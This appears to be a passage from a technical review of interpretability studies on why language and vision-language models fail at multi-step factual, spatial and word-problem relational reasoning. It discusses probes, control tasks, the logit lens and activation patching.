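Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to trace how the model reached correct answers. For a question like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the lower layers identify Maria by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. The vector at the second relation holds "spouse", and the upper layers use both to find Leopold. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact about Maria's husband. Training encourages the model to store that copy only for facts that appear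 as the second step of a training question.

Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that layer 5 still encoded both the intermediate entity and the second relation on the questions the model failed. An experimenter checking the middle of this network for missing relational information would have found that none was missing.

One test of the explanation was to make the first four layers and the last four share the same parameters, so that any fact available to the lower layers was also available to the upper ones. The model then slowly learned to answer questions built from isolated facts. The ordinary model, without shared parameters, had no trouble with isolated facts when it had to compare two people's ages, because it can look up both ages in the lower layers at the same time and doesn't need a second copy of them in the upper layers.

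This suggests that a relation might form too late in a word-pair analogy to be of use, because the higher layers may have no copy of the fact about *1984*.

### Later tests of the storage explanation

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) later narrowed the problem to the second step of a question. It found that models eventually learn to use an isolated fact as the first step but consistently fail to use one as the second.

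*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains the failure slightly differently. When a model answers a single-step question, it has found the answer by the middle layers, and the upper layers only convert it into an output, a conversion that a simple linear map could reproduce almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore get no practice in looking up an isolated fact from an internal vector. When the experimenters gave them that practice, using the isolated facts but no two-step questions, accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially.

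Running the same layers twice also helped. When the second step used an isolated fact, a GPT-style model run this way correctly answered 97 per cent of the questions if the first fact was ordinary and 84 per cent if it was isolated too. On questions built from real Wikidata facts, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent.

Sharing layers doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to models with shared parameters that had already learned the two-step task. The models could soon use a new fact in the first step. When the second step required a new fact, they still identified the intermediate entity correctly but couldn't complete the answer. Sharing parameters makes a fact available to more layers, but evidently the model also has to learn to retrieve it there. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) similarly links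 success on isolated facts to training data that lead a model to represent those facts in the same way as the ones it has practised combining.

He and colleagues also found the opposite case in models given extra training questions that used the isolated facts only as the second step. These models answered new questions about isolated facts well, but the logit lens didn't recover the correct intermediate entity from their middle layers. The models may have found a way to answer without it, or they may have represented it in a form the lens can't decode. The missing entity did coincide with a weakness, but only on a different test, where the models had to combine newly taught facts with old ones.

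## Spatial questions and word problems: failures with the relation still readable

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes them together with the text of the question. If the question is whether a cube is left or right of a sphere, the relation is visible in the picture, so the model doesn't have to recall a fact or infer the relation from an example. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found failures on such questions in which a probe could still read the right relation almost every time. These failures are the strongest counterexample to the idea that models fail because the relation is missing.

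### Left, right or behind

Ma and colleagues rendered three sets of 2,000 images. Each image shows two objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube, with one to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. They asked nine open-weight models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, where one object was relative to the other, and offered two, three or four relations as options. Because some models favour the first option, they repeated each question with the options in every possible order. An image counted as solved only if the model answered correctly in every order, which meant six correct answers for three options and 24 for four.

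Some models could tell left from right perfectly but chose "behind" when it was added as a third option. To study this pattern, Ma and colleagues looked at combinations of a model, an image set, a true relation, a wrong option and an added option. They kept only those where the model was correct on every image with two options and the added option lowered its accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. This left 55 cases in seven models, 36 of them in three LLaVA models.

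The selection makes the cases extreme and also excludes failures in which the model couldn't identify the relation at all. Before the selection, LLaVA-1.5-7B solved only 37 per cent of the images with two options, averaged over the three sets, and the 55 cases can't explain why it failed on the rest.

### Reading the relation from failed answers

For each model, Ma and colleagues trained a linear probe on residual-stream vectors from the last position of the prompt. They trained it on 800 questions the model had answered correctly, 200 for each relation, and tested it on 7,443 questions on which the model had wrongly chosen the added option. No scene appeared in both sets. The probe chose among four relations, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent. At the best layer for each model, the probe's accuracy averaged 99.8 per cent and was never below 98.5 per cent.

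Training the probe only on correctly answered questions makes this result more convincing. On those questions, the model's answer always matches the true relation, so the probe could have learned to read the model's upcoming answer. It would then have predicted the model's wrong answer, "behind", on the failed questions and scored close to zero. Instead it predicted the true relation, so that relation was still readable when the model was about to answer incorrectly. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, recovered the relation less often from failed analogies than from solved ones.

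The two findings are compatible because the models had to do different things. In every vision-language model, the probe's accuracy already exceeded 92 per cent at the first layer of the language part, so the image encoder had probably made the arrangement of the objects easy to read before the language part processed it much. In a word-pair analogy, by contrast, the language model has to work out a relation such as "author of" by itself. Belinkov notes that probes can extract much information even from random features, so the experiment is worth repeating with randomised language layers. If the probe could still read the relation, its readability would not depend on what the language layers had learned.

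### What the control probes rule out

The probes might score highly by using the text of the prompt rather than the relation in the image, since the answer options differ from question to question and always include the right one. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank image, recorded new vectors and trained new probes. Average accuracy fell to 13.7 per cent.

That is well below chance, probably because of how the questions were chosen. If a model tends to choose "behind" whenever it is an option, most of the questions it gets right with that option are ones where "behind" is true. A probe that sees only the text would learn to expect "behind" from the options, and this guess is always wrong on the failed questions. Consistent with this, the blank-image probes gave the added option a higher probability than the true relation. The probes with real images therefore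 overcame a misleading cue in the text.

The probe might also have memorised its training examples, since the vectors have up to 4,096 dimensions and there were only 800 examples. To test this, Ma and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The probes still fitted 99.1 per cent of the shuffled labels, which shows how easily they can memorise, but on new scenes they identified the true relation only 24.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance level.

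This control is weaker than the one that inspired it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the same words recur in the test set, a probe that memorises their labels does well there too. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

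| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe can reach almost the same score by memorising words. Ma and colleagues shuffled labels between individual examples, so nothing the probe memorised could help it with a new scene. The probe was therefore almost certain to score at chance as long as the training and test scenes were separate. The control confirms that separation, but it can't detect a shortcut based on something that appears in both sets.

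Detecting such a shortcut requires random labels assigned according to the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from reasoning problems, where a probe could predict success from a vector's position in the text because some positions have higher success rates. One control therefore gives all vectors from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, so that position no longer helps to separate successes from failures. For the spatial questions, an equivalent control could assign a random label to each region of the picture where the objects appear.

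Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble real language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the vectors come from a model with random weights, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. This matters when researchers compare layers, because a layer with a higher probe score may simply make individual words easier to recognise. In the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy at the first layer than at the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but higher selectivity at the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

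Ma and colleagues say their probe tests only what information the model retains. To test whether the model uses the relation, they could remove the direction the probe relies on and check whether the model can still answer the two-option question.

### Competition between the options

If the relation is still readable, something else must explain the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues propose that the word "behind" itself makes the model more likely to choose it, regardless of the picture. They call this spatial lexical bias. The results for different sets of options support this. The table's example is an object to the left, but the figures are averages over all 55 cases, whose true relations and added options vary.

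| Options in the example | Images solved |
|---|---|
| Left, right | 100% |
| Left, right, violin | 83.3% |
| Left, right, front | 50.2% |
| Left, right, behind | 2.2% |
| Left, right, front, behind | 3.8% |
| Left, front | 53.2% |
| Left, behind | 16.3% |

Adding an irrelevant word ("violin", "quartz" or "lantern") as a third option lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average, while adding the spatial word lowered it by 97.8. The models chose the spatial word in 97.7 per cent of their failures when it was present, but chose the irrelevant word in only 1.3 per cent of their failures when one was present. Any third option therefore makes the question somewhat harder, but the near-total failure depends on which word is added.

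"Violin" is easy to reject, though, because it can't answer a question about where something is. The remaining spatial relation, "front" in the example, is a better comparison. Adding it lowered the score by about 50 points, roughly halfway between the drops for an irrelevant word and the selected one. Much of the effect therefore comes from offering any other spatial relation, and the rest is specific to the word. Ma and colleagues selected cases where one particular word caused a large drop, so that word was bound to look worse than the alternatives.

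In the last row, where the only options were "left" and "behind", the models solved 16.3 per cent of the images, and in 27 of the 55 cases they solved none. A model that chooses correctly between "left" and "right" may therefore fail to choose correctly between "left" and "behind". Its success with the first pair may have come from "left" fitting better than "right", without the model identifying the cube as being on the left. The probe could read the information needed to exclude "behind", but the model may not have used it to do so.

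In the two-step factual questions, "Maria" competes with "Leopold" because the model needs her name to find the answer, but it doesn't need "behind" to find "left". The model may favour "behind" whatever the image shows, or it may misjudge depth in these images. Asking the same questions about a blank picture would help separate these explanations, since that preference should remain when there is no depth to misjudge.

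### Where the added word takes effect

Ma and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the network the answer changes. They paired prompts with and without the added option, where the model answered one correctly and the other wrongly. They then swapped the whole vector at the last position between the two runs, one layer at a time. Putting the vector from the successful run into the failed one restored the right answer from about 60 per cent of the way through the network. The reverse swap began to make correct answers wrong at about 64 per cent.

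Testing both directions is an advantage over Lee and colleagues' link copy, which they tested only as a repair. But by the upper layers, the vector at the last position may already contain the model's answer, so exchanging it would transfer that answer between runs regardless of what produced it. The experiment therefore shows when the model reaches an answer, but not whether the added word is what changes it.

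To trace the effect to the spatial word, Ma and colleagues compared its vectors with those for irrelevant words, then set the dimensions that differed most to zero at the position of the added option. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 of 896 dimensions at layer 5 raised accuracy from near zero to above 80 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 1,500 of 4,096 dimensions to reach the same level, and Qwen3-VL-8B never reached it.

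Zeroing the whole vector would come close to deleting the word from the list of options, so it isn't surprising that the model then does better. The comparison with random dimensions is more informative, because it shows that the word's effect depends on particular parts of its vector. In a case they had not used to choose the dimensions, Ma and colleagues set 200 selected dimensions to their values when an irrelevant word replaced the spatial one. This restored 66 per cent of the difference between the scores for the right answer and the added option, compared with 12 per cent for random dimensions.

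In the same model, the effect moves from the option to the last position. Replacing the vector at the added word helped up to layer 12 of 24, while replacing the one at the last position helped from layer 14. When Ma and colleagues repaired the vector at the added word at layer 12 but reset the last position to its failed state at layer 14, they lost 64 per cent of the improvement. This is consistent with the relation already being readable at the last position when a signal from "behind" arrives there and outweighs it. The evidence for this transfer comes from one small model and 30 prompts from a single case.

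### Retraining only the language part

If the image encoder already supplies the information needed, changing the language part alone should be enough to correct the errors. Ma and colleagues trained only the language part, using LoRA and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the right answer over a wrong one. The training images showed a single pair of objects, a ring and a pyramid, that did not appear in the test images. Each relation was the right answer as often as the wrong one, so the model couldn't improve just by learning to avoid "behind".

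On the 55 cases, the share of images solved rose from 2.2 to 91.7 per cent with three options and from 3.8 to 81.6 per cent with four. Accuracy with two options stayed at almost 100 per cent. Prompt instructions, such as to look carefully or eliminate wrong options first, helped far less, and the best one reached 10.7 per cent.

The repair is good evidence that the image encoder's output was sufficient, but weaker evidence that the training worked by making an added word less attractive. Across all nine models and six image sets, the share of questions solved rose from 28 to 62 per cent with four options, but also from 65 to 85 per cent with two. A two-option question has no added option, so the training must have changed something else too. It may have reduced a preference for the first option, or taught the language part to make better use of the visual information. Ma and colleagues say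 that the repair doesn't prove their proposed mechanism.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. When Ma and colleagues removed the options and asked for a one-word answer, one LLaVA model answered "right" for all 1,500 images in which the object was in front. They don't claim this preference has the same cause.

### The relation and the objects it connects

A probe could also score well by recovering the layout of the picture without the relation the question asks about. If a cup is to the left of a plate, asking where the cup is relative to the plate and asking where the plate is relative to the cup have opposite answers, although the layout is the same. A high probe score is therefore compatible with a model that represents where both objects are but fails to identify which one the question is about.

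In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found many errors of this kind in three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the two objects in questions that the models had answered wrongly. The models gave the same relation after the swap for 64 to 93 per cent of the errors about left and right or up and down. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to connect the relation to the right object, which researchers call a binding failure. The models may also fail to locate the objects, or ignore one and answer from the other's position in the picture.

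A model's fixed preference for a word explains some of these errors. About 64 per cent of the errors on one benchmark matched the answer the model gave to a blank image. However, many correct answers matched it too, and errors matched it more often than correct answers did only for left-right questions in two Qwen models. Swapping the objects in Ma and colleagues' test would help show what the probe detects. If its output were the same before and after the swap, it would be detecting the layout and not the relation.

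Models can give the wrong answer even when the relation is written out in full. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) examined models that wrote a short explanation before answering. After correctly writing that "F is in front of K", they were wrong on 2.4 per cent of questions that restated the relation, but on 29.5 per cent of converse questions, such as whether K is behind F. When the experimenters inserted the true statement themselves, Molmo-7B-D answered 99 per cent of the restatements correctly but only 17.1 per cent of the converse questions. The relation was already in the model's text, so the failure came from applying it in the other direction.

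### Relations that are harder to read

The near-perfect readings from rendered images don't extend to every spatial task. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a construction worker was near or far from an excavator. A probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, peaked at 0.823 in layer 21 of the language part and declined in the last layers. The models still had more information about distance than their answers reflected. The best single feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits vectors into many features, reached only 0.548, so an experimenter who looked for one feature that meant "near" would probably have concluded that the relation was missing.

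The result can also depend on which vector the experimenter reads. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied encoders that score how well a caption matches an image. On photographs of two objects, a linear readout could recover the left-right relation from the vector summarising the whole image, but nine of the ten encoders couldn't use it in their matching scores. On more controlled images, the summary vector preserved whether the objects were side by side but lost which one was on the left, while the vectors for the separate parts of the image still contained the left-right order. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports contrary evidence from the encoder CLIP, in which spatial relations were much less decodable than information about the words at every layer.

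*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025), a student project at ETH Zurich, compared several relations in one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The images showed simple shapes, some joined by arrows.

| Question | Model's accuracy | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| Which shapes does an arrow connect? | 51.2% | Readable throughout the network |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 92.1% | Close to chance throughout |
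| Where is one shape relative to the other? | 61.8% | Only weakly readable |

Geetha and colleagues grouped questions as "correct" or "false" by whether the true answer was positive or negative, not by whether the model answered correctly. The similar curves for the two groups therefore can't show whether the relation is missing when the model fails. Geetha and colleagues nonetheless interpret the first row as a relation that the model encodes equally well whether its answer is right or wrong, and the third as one that is poorly readable in both cases.

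The second row is more useful because it shows how misleading a poor probe score can be. The model almost always identified the arrow's direction correctly, so the information must have been somewhere in the network. The probes received attention maps averaged over many heads. These maps record which positions the model attended to but not the content it retrieved from them, and averaging may have removed further detail.

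### Objects that still influence the answer at late layers

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, compared right and wrong answers to multi-step questions about photographs, such as which piece of furniture is to the right of a white refrigerator. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 44.8 per cent of the 500 relational questions correctly. The researchers used attention knockout to block attention from the answer position to the object that determines the answer, one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer dropped.

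At the most sensitive layer, the average drop was 0.298 on failed questions and 0.164 on solved ones, which lowers the right answer's probability by about 26 and 15 per cent respectively. The difference was greatest in layers 28 to 35 of 36. Gupta and colleagues conclude that on failed questions, the model keeps retrieving the object itself when it should be working out the relation, and that this harms the answer.

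The second part of that conclusion doesn't follow from their measure. Blocking the object made the right answer less likely on average, even on questions the model got wrong, so access to the object was helping. The result better fits competition between answers, in which information supporting the right answer still reached the answer position at late layers but another answer scored higher.

The larger drop on failed questions may also occur because right answers usually have lower probabilities on those questions. If blocking an object weakens the right answer by the same amount relative to its competitors on two questions, a probability of 90 per cent might fall to 87, while one of 20 per cent might fall to 16, a much larger proportional loss. Some difference would therefore appear even if the model used the object in the same way on both. This can't fully explain the researchers' broader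 results, because on questions about selecting an object, removing the object's information had a larger effect when the model was right.

The relational effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and did not appear in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On another benchmark that requires only one spatial judgement, right and wrong answers differed mainly in how the model processed the object's own vectors. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models fail on single-step questions while encoding the objects, and on multi-step questions at a later stage.

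### Equations in word problems

An unreviewed project on mathematics word problems, *Concept Probing in Large LLMs*, tested the missing-relation explanation under the name "relation collapse". It used two small text-only models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, and two problems. In one, the model had to find the largest rectangular field a farmer can enclose with a given length of fence, and in the other, the speed of a falling ball when it lands. The project varied the wording and numbers, generated 32 solutions to each version, and paired right solutions with wrong ones to the same prompt, which gave about 632 pairs. Because both solutions in a pair answer the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain a gap between them, as they could in the analogy study.

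Linear probes then identified the type of relation at each mathematical operator in the written solutions, such as whether the operator belonged to the perimeter or the area equation. From a quarter of the way through the network onward, the probes' F1 scores were between 0.94 and 1.00, and the scores for right and wrong solutions never differed by more than about 0.03. The project therefore rejected relation collapse as the cause of the errors.

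This is only minor evidence, because the model had already written at least part of the equation before the probe read it. The text just before an operator often shows which equation the operator belongs to, so the probe could recover the relation even if the model had chosen the wrong equation for the problem. The project also evaluated the probes separately on right and wrong solutions. Separately fitted probes could recover the relation even if it took a different form in the wrong solutions, whereas Ma and colleagues' probes were trained on successes and tested on failures.

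A sequel, *Representation Engineering of LLM Reasoning*, extended the readings to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The type of relation was again almost perfectly readable, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model and problem. Readings of whether the model had attached the right number to the relation were much less consistent, with scores from 0.47 to 1.00. A model might therefore encode that the problem calls for the perimeter equation and still put the wrong length into it.
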